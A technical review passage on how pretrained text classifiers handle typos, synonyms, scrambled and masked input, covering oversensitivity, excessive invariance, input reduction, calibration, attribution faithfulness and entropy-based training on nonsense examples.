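# Training text classifiers on ungrammatical and perturbed input: effects on robustness, use of context and faithfulness of explanations

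## What should a text classifier do with damaged input?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories. For example, mail services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary messages, and a sentiment classifier labels a film review "positive" or "negative". Classifiers handle clean text well but can be erratic on damaged text. A single typo may reverse the answer, while shuffling the words into nonsense may not change it. Researchers have tried to correct both faults by adding damaged text to the training data. To judge whether that helps, we need to know what a classifier should do with damaged text, which depends on the type of damage.

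Most of the classifiers in this literature start from a pretrained language model such as BERT or its variant RoBERTa. During pretraining, developers hide words in a very large collection of text and adjust the model until it predicts them well. To fine-tune the model for one task, engineers add a small output layer, feed in examples with known labels, and adjust the model's weights so that the correct label gets a higher score. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding.

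The output layer produces one raw score per label, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With two labels and scores *s*₊ and *s*₋, the probability of "positive" is exp(*s*₊) / (exp(*s*₊) + exp(*s*₋)), so scores of 2 and −1 give about 95% positive and 5% negative. The classifier's confidence is the probability of the label it picks. The probabilities add up to 100% for any input, including a recipe or a row of random letters, so a two-label classifier cannot answer "neither". The closest it can get is an even split. A confidence of 95% also does not necessarily mean a 95% chance of being right. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) warn in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* that a neural model's confidence is not a robust estimate of its uncertainty.

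*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) uses a short review, labelled positive, as an illustration. The review makes a convenient test case.

| Change | Text | Appropriate output |
|---|---|---|
| None | A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness | Positive |
| Typo | A triumph, relentless and beuatiful in its downbeat darkness | Positive |
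| Synonym | A triumph, relentless and gorgeous in its downbeat darkness | Positive |
| Scrambling | darkness a in beautiful relentless its and triumph downbeat | No confident answer |
| One word hidden | A triumph, relentless and (hidden) in its downbeat darkness | Positive, perhaps with less confidence |
| Two words hidden | A (hidden), relentless and (hidden) in its downbeat darkness | Close to an even split |

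### Typos and synonyms

A perturbation is any change to an input text. If the correct label stays the same, the perturbation is label-preserving, and the classifier should keep its answer. People can usually read text with typos easily. Pruthi and colleagues allow edits only to the inner letters of longer words, citing psycholinguistic studies in which people could still read text with jumbled inner letters. The same typo affects a classifier more. A model with a fixed list of whole words replaces "beuatiful" with a symbol for unknown words, and a model that splits words into fragments receives different fragments with different embeddings. But a typo can also change the meaning for people, as when swapping two inner letters turns "scared" into "sacred".

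When a synonym replaces a word, a classifier should keep its label if the meaning stays the same. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, give the example of a review that complains of characters in "contrived situations". Changing this to "engineered circumstances" preserves the complaint, so the label should stay the same. But the same method also replaced "shows" with "testify" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, argue that automatic word-substitution attacks mostly fail to preserve meaning. If a substitution changes the meaning, a changed label is not evidence of a fault in the classifier.

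Whether a perturbation preserves the label also depends on the task. Replacing "kid" with "girl" will rarely change the sentiment of a review. But the same swap can change the label in natural language inference, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. Jin and colleagues point out that "a kid with red hat is running" supports "a kid is running" but leaves "a girl is running" undetermined.

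### Scrambled words

In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) call a change to a text a destructive transformation if none of the task's labels applies afterwards. Examples include sorting the words alphabetically, or shuffling them until no pair of neighbouring words from the original remains, as in the table. They say a reliable classifier should have a confidence near 1/*N* on such input, where *N* is the number of labels, and its predictions should match those on the intact texts no more often than chance.

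Natural language inference gives the clearest example of damaged input that no label fits. If the second sentence is nonsense, it neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. "Neutral" doesn't fit either, because that label describes a relation between two meaningful sentences.

Sentiment is more debatable. A person who saw "triumph" and "beautiful" in the scrambled review would probably guess that the critic liked the film, which is a sensible guess about the original. If the task is to classify the text as given, however, the classifier should withhold an answer, because the scrambled text expresses no opinion. A confident "positive" would also hide the damage from the user. Withholding an answer seems better when people act on the output without seeing the input. But this standard depends on what the classifier is for, and readers who reject it will see less fault in a classifier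 that answers anyway.

The same type of edit can call for different responses. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, swap a few neighbouring words, turning "I don't want you to go" into "I don't want to you go", and count this among the edits that should not change a model's output. Non-native speakers make such mistakes, and readers still understand them easily. When all the words are shuffled, the classifier should give no answer, but no fixed number of moved words separates the two cases.

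### Hidden words

Masking replaces words with a neutral placeholder, which removes information without adding anything false. The appropriate response depends on what remains. Feng and colleagues discuss a passage that says where two American football teams trained, and the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The question can still be answered without "the", but without "Broncos" it has no determinate answer because it could refer to either team.

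Probability theory supplies an ideal. The classifier should behave as if it had filled the gaps in every plausible way, classified each completed text, and averaged the results with the likelier completions counting for more:

*p*(label | visible words) = Σ *p*(completion | visible words) × *p*(label | completed text)

If only "beautiful" is hidden, nearly every natural completion of the review is still praise. If "triumph" is hidden too, "masterpiece" and "tender" fit the gaps as well as "slog" and "monotonous" do. If half the plausible completions were favourable, the correct output would be 50%, because the visible words no longer reveal the review's opinion. The correct output for the scrambled text is also 50%, but the reason there is that the text is no longer a review.

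### Two opposite faults

A classifier is oversensitive when a small, harmless change to the input flips its answer, and excessively invariant when its answer stays the same even though the meaning has changed or disappeared. Working on images, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that networks have both faults at once. Niu and Bansal call the faults over-sensitivity and over-stability, while Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, write of "fickle" and "obstinate" examples.

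Chen and colleagues also define oversensitivity and excessive invariance exactly. Let *f* be the classifier, *O* an imaginary oracle that always returns the true label, *x* a text that *f* classifies correctly and *x′* an altered version from some permitted set. The altered text exposes oversensitivity if *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*) although *O*(*x′*) = *O*(*x*). It exposes excessive invariance if *f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*) although *O*(*x′*) ≠ *O*(*x*).

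The second definition covers a review in which an antonym has turned praise into criticism. It fits nonsense less well, because the oracle has no ordinary label for it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) give their oracle an extra "garbage class" for such inputs, then exclude those inputs from their definition of the fault. A classifier should switch to the other label when the meaning is reversed but commit to no label when it is erased, so training it to do the first does not automatically teach it to do the second.

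Reducing oversensitivity can make excessive invariance worse, and Tramèr and colleagues trace the problem to how distance between texts is measured. Robustness training usually teaches the classifier to give the same answer for all altered versions within a set distance of each training text. If a text with a different true label is closer to *x* than another text with the same label as *x*, no distance is right, because any distance large enough to include the text with the same label also includes the one with a different label.

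If distance is the number of changed words, "A masterpiece, unrelenting and gorgeous in its gloomy darkness" is four words from the original review and is still praise, while "A failure, relentless and ugly in its downbeat darkness" is two words away and is negative. A neighbourhood of one changed word excludes the favourable paraphrase, so training does not protect it. A neighbourhood of four includes the negative review, so training teaches the classifier to call it positive. A neighbourhood of two or three has both problems.

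Practical methods allow only substitutes that score as similar to the original word. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it because, as Chen and colleagues note, a substitute with a high similarity score may still change the meaning. A perfect distance measure would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as the classification task, since anyone who had it could label any new input by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

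A classifier can in principle avoid both faults, as the oracle does, but training can't rely on rewarding it only for keeping its prediction when the input changes. Chen and colleagues therefore train on examples where the prediction should stay the same together with examples where it should change. There is also a risk in the other direction, since a classifier that has learned to give up on odd word order might give up on a clumsy but readable review by someone writing in a second language.

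Ordinary training can produce excessive invariance even without a robustness method. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this partly to cross-entropy, the standard training loss, which rewards a high probability for the correct label. If "triumph" is enough to produce that high probability for the film review, the loss may do little to make the classifier use the other words.

### Relying on context

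Here, a classifier relies on context if its prediction depends on how the words combine, not only on which words occur. Linguists call meaning that depends on this combination compositional. *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (2024) treats it as the basis of comprehension, which requires a model to distinguish the logical relations within sentences.

The phrases "not good, but bad" and "not bad, but good" contain the same four words but express opposite verdicts. A classifier that gives each word a fixed score and adds up the scores will reach the same total for both, whatever the scores are, so it must misclassify one of them.

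Real reviews are full of milder cases. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) lists fragments such as "a bravura exercise in emptiness", where an admiring word is part of a complaint, and "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", where "skip" is part of a recommendation. Similarly, "relentless", "downbeat" and "darkness" in the running example could all be complaints, but they are praise here because the critic finds the film beautiful in those respects.

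A classifier must be sensitive to word order to use context, but this sensitivity is only weak evidence that it does. A crude rule that classifies by the adjective after "but" gets both four-word phrases right, yet it labels "anything but good" as positive. Similarly, a classifier could learn to detect scrambled text from odd combinations of neighbouring words and still classify intact reviews by the word "triumph" alone.

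### Explaining a prediction

One way to find out which words a classifier used is to compute an attribution, a score for each token's contribution to the prediction. Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn and records how far the probability of the predicted label falls. Gradient methods estimate a word's influence from how fast the output changes when the word's embedding changes slightly. Integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), adds up these gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline to the actual input. For text, the baseline might be an all-zero embedding.

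If deleting "triumph" lowered the probability of "positive" from 97% to 80%, leave-one-out would give the word a score of 0.17. But the shortened text is itself damaged input, so the score is only as informative as the classifier's response to that text.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An attribution that highlights "triumph" and "beautiful" looks reasonable, but it is unfaithful if the classifier relied on the comma. If an attribution highlights the comma, most readers will think the explanation is wrong, even though it may have revealed a flaw in the classifier.

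Readers' approval cannot establish that an explanation is faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Nor can an explanation's usefulness establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions, but every one would misrepresent what the classifier had done. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) also distinguishes between faithfulness, plausibility and utility for today's language models.

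Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and loses something. Attributions lose some information about context because, as Sun notes, single-token scores cannot capture interactions between tokens. In "not bad", the favourable meaning comes from the pair, so any division of the credit between the two words is partly arbitrary. A classifier that relied more on context could therefore be harder to explain faithfully with a score per word, even though it would be the better classifier.

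## How do ordinary classifiers respond to nonsense?

Leave-one-out scores a word by how far the classifier's confidence falls when the word is removed. If the scores are sound, deleting the lowest-scoring words should leave the words that matter. Feng and colleagues did this with three models and were often left with only a word or two that made no sense to people. The models still gave their original answers, with much the same confidence.

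### Input reduction

Feng and colleagues call their procedure input reduction. Leave-one-out needs a separate run of the model for every word, so they approximate each word's score by the dot product of its embedding and the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding. This gives all the scores at once. They remove the word with the lowest score, rescore the remaining words, and continue as long as the prediction stays the same.

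Always removing the lowest-scoring word may not produce the shortest text, because removing the second or third lowest first sometimes works better. Feng and colleagues therefore add a beam search, which considers the five lowest-scoring words at each step and follows several shortened versions in parallel.

One of their models answers questions from SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a span of text from an accompanying paragraph. They shortened the question and left the paragraph unchanged. In one example, Tesla spends money from John Jacob Astor IV on experiments in Colorado Springs. When asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model chose the Colorado Springs experiments with a confidence of 0.78. After input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

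The earlier question about where the Broncos practised shows how this happens. The procedure first removed "Broncos", which is essential to the question. The model's confidence stayed near 0.9 as the question shrank to "Where did practice Super?" and fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 only when "Where" was also removed. Leave-one-out would correctly have given "Broncos" a low score here, so Feng and colleagues blame the model rather than the explanation method.

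One group of crowd workers saw 200 original examples per task and another saw the shortened versions, as a check that the shortened texts were really meaningless. On SQuAD, the workers' F1 score, which measures how much an answer overlaps with the correct one, fell from 80.58 to 31.72. On natural language inference, the drop depended on the correct label. Accuracy fell from 76.4% to 27.7% for "entailment", from 76.2% to 60.6% for "contradiction", and from 55.4% to 52.7% for "neutral". Perhaps workers avoided "entailment" whenever a one-word hypothesis gave them no basis for a judgment. Some of the single words may also have really contradicted the premise, in which case those inputs weren't nonsense.

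Input reduction searches for fragments that keep the classifier's prediction the same. It therefore shows that such fragments exist for most inputs, but not how often a classifier would be confident about damaged text that wasn't selected this way. The fragments can have the same effect on another model. When Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced hypotheses to a model with a different architecture, it predicted the same label 81.3% of the time. The two models had probably learned the same associations between single words and labels.

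All three models in the study predate BERT.

### Nine destructive transformations

Gupta and colleagues damaged texts using fixed rules and gave them to a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The datasets covered natural language inference (MNLI and SNLI), paraphrase detection (QQP and MRPC) and the sentiment of sentences from film reviews (SST-2). When the input was a pair of texts, they damaged only one.

Four of Gupta and colleagues' nine operations reorder the words. Another four use gradient scores like those in input reduction to find the less important half of the tokens, or the single most important one. The last, PBSMT, is named after phrase-based statistical machine translation, an older technique that joins phrases according to how often they occur together. They trained a separate generator on the examples of each label, so its output is full of phrases typical of that label but rarely makes sense.

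| Operation | Effect | People who called it invalid | Agreement, MNLI | Agreement, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | Puts the words in alphabetical order | 94.1% | 79.1% | 83.3% |
| Reverse | Reverses the word order | 95.6% | 76.9% | 82.5% |
| Shuffle | Shuffles until no neighbouring pair survives | 94.2% | 79.4% | 84.8% |
| CopySort | Replaces one text with a sorted copy of the other | 95.4% | 90.5% | n/a |
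| Drop | Deletes the less important half | 85.8% | 69.4% | 82.5% |
| Repeat | Overwrites that half with an important token | 100% | 49.7% | 81.3% |
| Replace | Overwrites that half with random tokens | 91.2% | 63.0% | 78.1% |
| CopyOne | Replaces one text with the other's most important token | 100% | 80.4% | n/a |
| PBSMT | Generates text from phrases typical of a label | 79.9% | 57.0% | 75.2% |
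| Guessing | | | 33.3% | 50.0% |

The third column comes from a check in which three crowd workers judged each of 900 damaged and 900 intact sentences, and the majority decided. They judged 7.8% of the intact sentences invalid. PBSMT did worst in the check, with about a fifth of its output judged meaningful, so its agreement figures are harder to interpret.

Agreement is the share of texts that keep their label after the damage. That comparison would be pointless for CopySort and CopyOne, which discard one of the original texts. For these, Gupta and colleagues count how often the classifier predicts "entailment", because earlier work had found that inference models tend to choose it when two texts share words. The 90.5% for CopySort therefore measures a known bias and is not comparable with the 79.4% for Shuffle.

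Shuffle is the cleanest test because it uses no information about the classifier. In a similar case, sorting the words alphabetically turned the hypothesis "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past" into "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the", and RoBERTa's probability for "entailment" fell from 0.99 to 0.97. Agreement is lower for operations that delete or overwrite words, even though they keep the tokens the classifier relied on most.

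RoBERTa was also nearly as confident on damaged inputs as on intact text. Its average confidence on damaged inputs was 92.5% on SNLI, 94.6% on MNLI (compared with 98.3% on intact examples) and over 97% on the other three datasets. If it had detected the damage, its confidence on MNLI, which has three labels, would have been close to 33%. Someone who saw only its output would have had little reason to suspect that the input was damaged.

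### A hundred orders for each sentence

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, tested word order alone. They made 100 scrambled versions of each premise and hypothesis, moving every word from its original position, and gave them to models trained on MNLI. In their best-known result, RoBERTa-large labelled at least one scrambled version correctly for 98.7% of the examples. That is higher than its 90.6% accuracy on the intact examples, but it is weak evidence of a fault, because a program that picked one of three labels at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts.

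A better measure is the average share of scrambled versions that got the correct label, among examples that RoBERTa classified correctly when intact. This share was 70.7%. A classifier that ignored word order would score 100%, and random guessing would score about 33%. Word order therefore affected RoBERTa, but much less than one would expect if it needed a readable sentence. This is lower than Gupta and colleagues' 79.4%, perhaps because Sinha and colleagues scrambled both sentences.

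They found a similar rate, 72.6%, on a Chinese dataset, so the result does not depend on English. The models' probabilities were also concentrated on one label, as in Gupta and colleagues' results.

One possible explanation is that shuffling leaves some neighbouring words together. These surviving pairs help, but pretrained models still correctly labelled about 66% of scrambled versions when almost none of the original pairs remained. Sinha and colleagues also found that these models did better when words landed next to the parts of speech that usually surround them, and speculate that the models partly reconstruct the original sentence from what usually appears next to each word. If so, the answers are less absurd than they seem, though the high confidence still needs explaining.

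### Explanations that fall short

Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on versions of their SQuAD model saved after each pass through the training data, and the early versions behaved much like the final one. This is evidence against overfitting as the cause of this behavior, although training for too long on the same examples can make a model overconfident.

Poor calibration is a related suspect. A classifier is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. RoBERTa's average confidence on intact MNLI examples was about 11 points higher than its accuracy. Gupta and colleagues tried three standard remedies:

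- Label smoothing trains the model towards a mixture of the correct label and an even split.
- Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already gets right.
- Temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a constant before softmax.

All three reduced calibration error on intact text, in the best case from 0.11 to 0.05. But agreement on reordered text only fell from 82.4% to between 80% and 82%.

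Agreement is the wrong measure for temperature scaling, because dividing the scores by a positive constant never changes which label scores highest. Gupta and colleagues chose a constant of 3.21. With the scores of 2 and −1 from the earlier example, this lowers the probability of "positive" from 95% to 72%, but the prediction is still "positive". The calibrated classifier's confidence on nonsense would have been more informative. However, Feng and colleagues point out a general reason to doubt that calibration solves the problem. Calibration matches confidence to accuracy across a whole set of ordinary examples and does not correct the confidence on particular inputs such as "did".

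ELECTRA and BART were pretrained on tasks that might make a model more alert to damaged text, but their agreement on MNLI was similar to that of BERT and RoBERTa. BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in hidden words. ELECTRA learns to spot words that another model has swapped in, and part of BART's pretraining consists of putting shuffled sentences back in order. Averaged over the transformations, agreement was 68.8% for ELECTRA and 70.0% for BART, compared with 67.1% for BERT and 71.7% for RoBERTa. Fine-tuning to choose between three labels gave ELECTRA no reason to use whatever it had learned about misplaced words.

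Gupta and colleagues also tested recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time and so have word order built into their design. A recurrent model without language-model pretraining had an agreement of 74.2% on reordered text, lower than RoBERTa's 82.4% but still far above 33%. On the operations that delete or overwrite words, it did worse than RoBERTa, with a higher agreement of 75.3% against 65.6%. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, the older recurrent and convolutional models kept the correct label more often than RoBERTa when words were reordered, although they were less confident about it.

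The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa did slightly worse than the smaller ones, with agreement about two points higher. But the largest of these models has 355 million parameters, so the comparison doesn't support conclusions about language models hundreds of times larger.

The remaining explanation is the training data. Single words in it may predict the label well enough, and ordinary training never penalises a classifier for being confident about nonsense. Gupta and colleagues favour this explanation, and support it by showing that models trained only on shuffled text did almost as well on intact text as models trained normally.

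### Does scrambled text have a correct label?

All these criticisms of classifiers assume that scrambled text has no correct label. Gupta and colleagues tested this by asking crowd workers to try to reconstruct damaged inputs and then label them. The workers' accuracy was close to guessing, at 35% on MNLI and 49% on SST-2, compared with 77% and 83% on intact examples.

In *Out of Order* (2020), a RoBERTa sentiment classifier labelled "the film thrilling performances are 's" positive with a confidence of 1.00. A person would surely call it positive too. *Out of Order* estimates that a single prominent word is enough to label at least 60% of the SST-2 validation examples correctly.

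The 49% is an average over all the transformations that apply to reviews. Some of these remove words, but that alone doesn't explain the low score. Three of the seven operations that apply to a single text only reorder the words. If workers had scored 75% on those three, they would have had to score about 30% on the other four, far worse than guessing, to average 49%. So they apparently struggled with reordered reviews too. They may not have tried very hard, however, since their 83% on intact reviews is well below RoBERTa's 94%. The 83% is also based on only 50 examples.

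Sinha and colleagues gave 200 scrambled inference examples to two experts, who labelled 58.1% and 37.8% of them correctly. They contrast this with RoBERTa's perfect score, but that score is an artefact of selection, because they had picked only examples that RoBERTa labelled correctly. The better expert scored clearly above the 33% expected from guessing, which means that some information about the label had survived the scrambling.

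Some researchers make the opposite assumption. *ShufText* (2021), a method for testing classifiers, shuffles the words of a test set and keeps the original labels. In a banking application, "bank balance my what is" is still labelled as a request for the balance. Even so, *ShufText* treats high confidence on such input as a sign that the classifier relies on keywords.

The assumption is much less reasonable when the label depends on who did what to whom. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) describes an algorithm that uses the language model GPT-2 to find a likely order for a given set of words. The algorithm turned "The mouse chases the cat" into "The cat chases the mouse", and it changed a bet in which the winner owes the loser 50 dollars into one in which the loser pays. Both versions are good English, but a hypothesis that follows from one may contradict the other.

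The averaging rule for hidden words could settle the dispute, at least if the task is to guess the label of the original text. The classifier would average over plausible original word orders instead of plausible completions. Nearly every order of the words in the "thrilling" review is favourable, so a confident "positive" is correct. In the mouse and cat example, different orders lead to different labels, so the output should be uncertain. If the task is to judge the text as it stands, Gupta and colleagues' standard applies and no label is right. Sinha and colleagues consider another standard, under which a model could answer "neutral" to every scrambled pair because a meaningless sentence implies nothing.

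If shuffled reviews keep their sentiment labels, RoBERTa is still overconfident on them, but by far less than the gap between 99% and 50% suggests. It classified 94.0% of the intact SST-2 reviews correctly and changed its answer on 15.2% of the shuffled ones. Its accuracy on shuffled reviews was therefore between about 79% and 91%, depending on how many of the changes corrected a mistake. Its average confidence on them was 99.2%, so it was overconfident by 8 to 20 points, compared with about 6 points on intact reviews. The evidence from inference is more damaging, because even people who tried to reconstruct the text in that task mostly failed.

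People also disagree about what counts as nonsense. In *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, Olsen and Padó (2026) had raters score 200 sentences from five datasets of supposedly impossible or meaningless English. By those scores, only 45.5% were purely nonsensical, and the share fell to 24.5% when a language model supplied a context. "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" made almost complete sense after a description of lightning that made the figures in a painting seem to move. The raters agreed with each other only weakly. Most of these sentences are grammatical, though, so the study doesn't show that a context could make an alphabetical list of words meaningful.

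### Large language models and scrambled text

Researchers have mostly tested whether large language models can restore or use scrambled text, rather than how confident the models are when they label it. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023), in *Unnatural Error Correction*, scrambled all the letters within each word and asked GPT-4 to recover the sentence. GPT-4 reduced the number of single-letter edits separating the text from the original by 95%. When it answered questions about the scrambled text, it kept 87.8% of the advantage that intact text had over random letters. People find such text very hard to read, so whether a change destroys the meaning depends partly on the reader. But the words stayed in their places, so this experiment tested an extreme form of typos and did not repeat Gupta and colleagues' experiment.

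Two later studies help explain why scrambled letters do so little harm. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti, 2025) examines scrambling that leaves the first and last letters in place, and argues that it makes few English words indistinguishable from each other. The words that do become indistinguishable, such as "form" and "from", tend to occur in very different contexts. A BERT model trained from scratch on such scrambled text lost less performance than expected. According to *Word Form Matters* (2025), large language models rely mainly on the letters of a scrambled word, whereas people rely more on context as the scrambling gets worse.

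Restoring the order of larger units is harder. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, scrambled fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. They avoided whole sentences because a scrambled sentence often has several valid orders, an ambiguity that also makes its label uncertain. None of the twelve models restored more than about 31% of the expressions when answering directly, although they often explained the meaning correctly. Reasoning step by step raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 20% to 62%, but most of the others gained much less. A model can identify the meaning of a jumbled expression without restoring its order, much as a sentiment classifier can find "thrilling" in a jumbled review.

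*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent parallel to shuffling a classifier's input. They shuffled all the words in the reasoning that three language models had written for hard problems, then made each model answer immediately from its own shuffled reasoning. On competition mathematics, DeepSeek-V3.1 stayed at about 90% accuracy and OLMo-3.1 at 78%, while GPT-OSS fell from 91% to 62%. With random words in place of the reasoning, no model scored above 4%. A version of OLMo with only pretraining tolerated shuffling just as well, so the tolerance does not come from later training in reasoning or following instructions.

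This result doesn't quite show understanding without word order, because the answers are whole numbers that usually appear somewhere in the reasoning, and hiding the digits reduced accuracy to zero. Shuffling did far more harm when the task was to write a program. OLMo's success rate fell from 56% to 0.25%, below the 8% it achieved with no reasoning, and the other two models' rates fell to about 30%. As with the classifiers, word order mattered less when the answer could be found in the words alone.

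Olsen and Padó asked two small language models directly whether odd sentences made sense. Both rated the sentences as less sensible than people did, and Llama 3.1 most often gave the lowest possible score. Olsen and Padó suggest that the models failed to consider contexts in which the sentences would make sense, even though they could produce such contexts when asked.

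## How can a classifier be trained to recognise nonsense?

Ordinary training doesn't teach a classifier to assign low confidence to nonsense, because every training text has one of the task's labels. Nonsense can be added to the training data, but each example needs a target, and none of the task's labels fits. Researchers have either trained the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the existing labels when the input is nonsense or added an extra label for nonsense.

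### Rewarding uncertainty

Entropy regularisation trains the classifier towards an even spread. Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is distributed:

*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

An output of 97% positive and 3% negative has an entropy of −0.97 ln 0.97 − 0.03 ln 0.03, or 0.135 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). An even split between two labels has the maximum entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and complete certainty has an entropy of zero.

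Feng and colleagues adjust the classifier's weights to maximise this sum:

Σ ln *p*(correct label | real text) + λ Σ *H*(output on nonsense)

The left-hand term is the log-likelihood, which ordinary training also maximises. The right-hand term rewards uncertainty about nonsense, measured as entropy, and λ sets its weight. Maximising entropy alone would not be useful, since a classifier could do so by predicting 50% for every input.

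Most training software minimises a loss instead of maximising a score, so the loss should be the cross-entropy minus λ times the entropy. Gupta and colleagues print a plus sign instead. Minimising their formula as printed would make the classifier even more certain about nonsense, pushing the 0.135 towards zero. The error is probably only in the printed formula, because the classifier's uncertainty about nonsense rose after training. Sinha and colleagues make a similar error, printing a minimum where their formula should have a maximum.

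The two terms can conflict. A classifier that ignores word order must give a review and its shuffled copy the same output. With one shuffled copy per review and λ = 1, the combined loss is lowest when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 78% on both. With λ = 0.1, the value Gupta and colleagues used, that probability rises above 99.9%, so the training would barely reduce the classifier's confidence on nonsense. Entropy regularisation can therefore work only if the classifier finds some difference between real text and nonsense.

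With entropy as the training signal, a classifier that is almost certain about nonsense also learns very little from each example. Let *d* be the difference between the two raw scores and *p* the probability of the favoured label. The slope of the entropy with respect to *d* is −*d* *p*(1 − *p*). Its size is 0.10 when the classifier is 97% confident but only 0.001 when it is 99.99% confident.

*MASKER* (Moon, Mo and colleagues, 2020) uses a penalty that avoids this problem. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between an even split and the classifier's output, which for two labels is −½ ln *p* − ½ ln(1 − *p*) − ln 2. Its slope is *p* − ½, so the correction is 0.47 at 97% confidence and 0.50 at 99.99%. In principle this better suits a classifier like RoBERTa, which was almost certain even about shuffled film reviews.

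### Which nonsense to train on

Feng and colleagues created nonsense examples with input reduction, the procedure that had cut the question about Tesla down to "did". They applied it to every training example, and when the search found several equally short versions, they kept them all. They then fine-tuned the existing models, alternating between two batches of real examples and two batches of shortened ones.

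They set λ to only 0.001 on SQuAD and SNLI, but they used a separate copy of Adam, a standard optimiser, for each term. Adam divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients, so multiplying a whole term by a constant hardly changes the steps. If they multiplied the entropy term by λ, as is usual, the value of λ is a poor guide to how strongly that term influenced the models.

The table shows results before and after this fine-tuning. The last two columns come from crowd workers, who tried to answer the shortened examples and chose between each one and a version cut to the same length by removing random words.

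| Task | Model's accuracy on intact text | Average length after reduction, in words | People's accuracy on reduced text | Preferred to random version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.41% → 78.03% | 2.27 → 4.97 | 31.72 → 51.61 (F1) | 53.70% → 62.75% |
| SNLI, all labels | 85.71% → 85.72% | 1.50 → 2.20 | | |
| SNLI, entailment | | | 27.66% → 32.37% | 42.31% → 50.62% |
| SNLI, neutral | | | 52.66% → 50.50% | 50.64% → 58.94% |
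| SNLI, contradiction | | | 60.60% → 63.90% | 49.87% → 56.92% |

The models' accuracy on intact text barely changed. Input reduction now stopped earlier, because the models changed their answers after fewer words were removed. The Tesla question shrank to "spend Astor money on ?" instead of "did", and the model's confidence in its answer was 0.52 instead of 0.91.

People's accuracy on the SQuAD questions would probably have risen anyway, since a five-word question gives the reader more information than a two-word one. The comparison with random versions is more informative because it holds length constant. It shows a clear improvement for SQuAD, but for entailment the workers' choices only reached chance level. Even on SQuAD, their score of 51.61 was far below the 80.58 they scored on intact questions. The training made the remaining fragments less absurd, but many were still poor questions.

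As a control, Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths. This neither improved accuracy on intact text nor made the reduced examples longer. A random two-word fragment of a question is usually nonsense too, so training on arbitrary nonsense was not enough. A likely reason is that the models often change their answers or lose confidence on random fragments without special training. Input reduction finds fragments on which they do neither, so training has more to correct.

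However, the control does not prove that training on random nonsense is useless. Feng and colleagues tested both versions with input reduction, the same procedure that had produced the training examples for one of them. Training on random fragments may have made the other version less confident about such fragments, but this test would not have detected that.

Sinha and colleagues got good results by training on randomly scrambled text and testing on text scrambled the same way. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI with one scrambled copy of each example, rewarding high-entropy (uncertain) predictions on the copies. Accuracy on intact examples was 90.8%, compared with 90.5% for ordinary training. The share of examples for which at least one of 100 scrambled versions received the correct label fell from 98.4% to 32.8%.

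That measure exaggerated the original fault, but the drop to 32.8% is still informative. A classifier that gave every scrambled pair the same label would be right for about a third of the examples, however many scrambled versions of each were tested. The trained model therefore seems to have given nearly all scrambled pairs the same label, presumably because its probabilities were almost even and a small constant bias determined which was highest. With three equally common labels, a classifier that has no information about the correct one cannot score below a third on average, so the result is about as good as this measure allows. Sinha and colleagues nevertheless see room for improvement, noting that no model got close to zero.

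*MASKER* tests a classifier on real reviews from unfamiliar categories rather than on the kind of nonsense used in training. Moon and colleagues trained BERT to identify the product category of Amazon reviews, using a quarter of the 50 categories. They made the training nonsense by keeping certain keywords in each review and masking other words at random. They then measured how well BERT's confidence separated reviews in the training categories from reviews in the others, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect separation scores 100.

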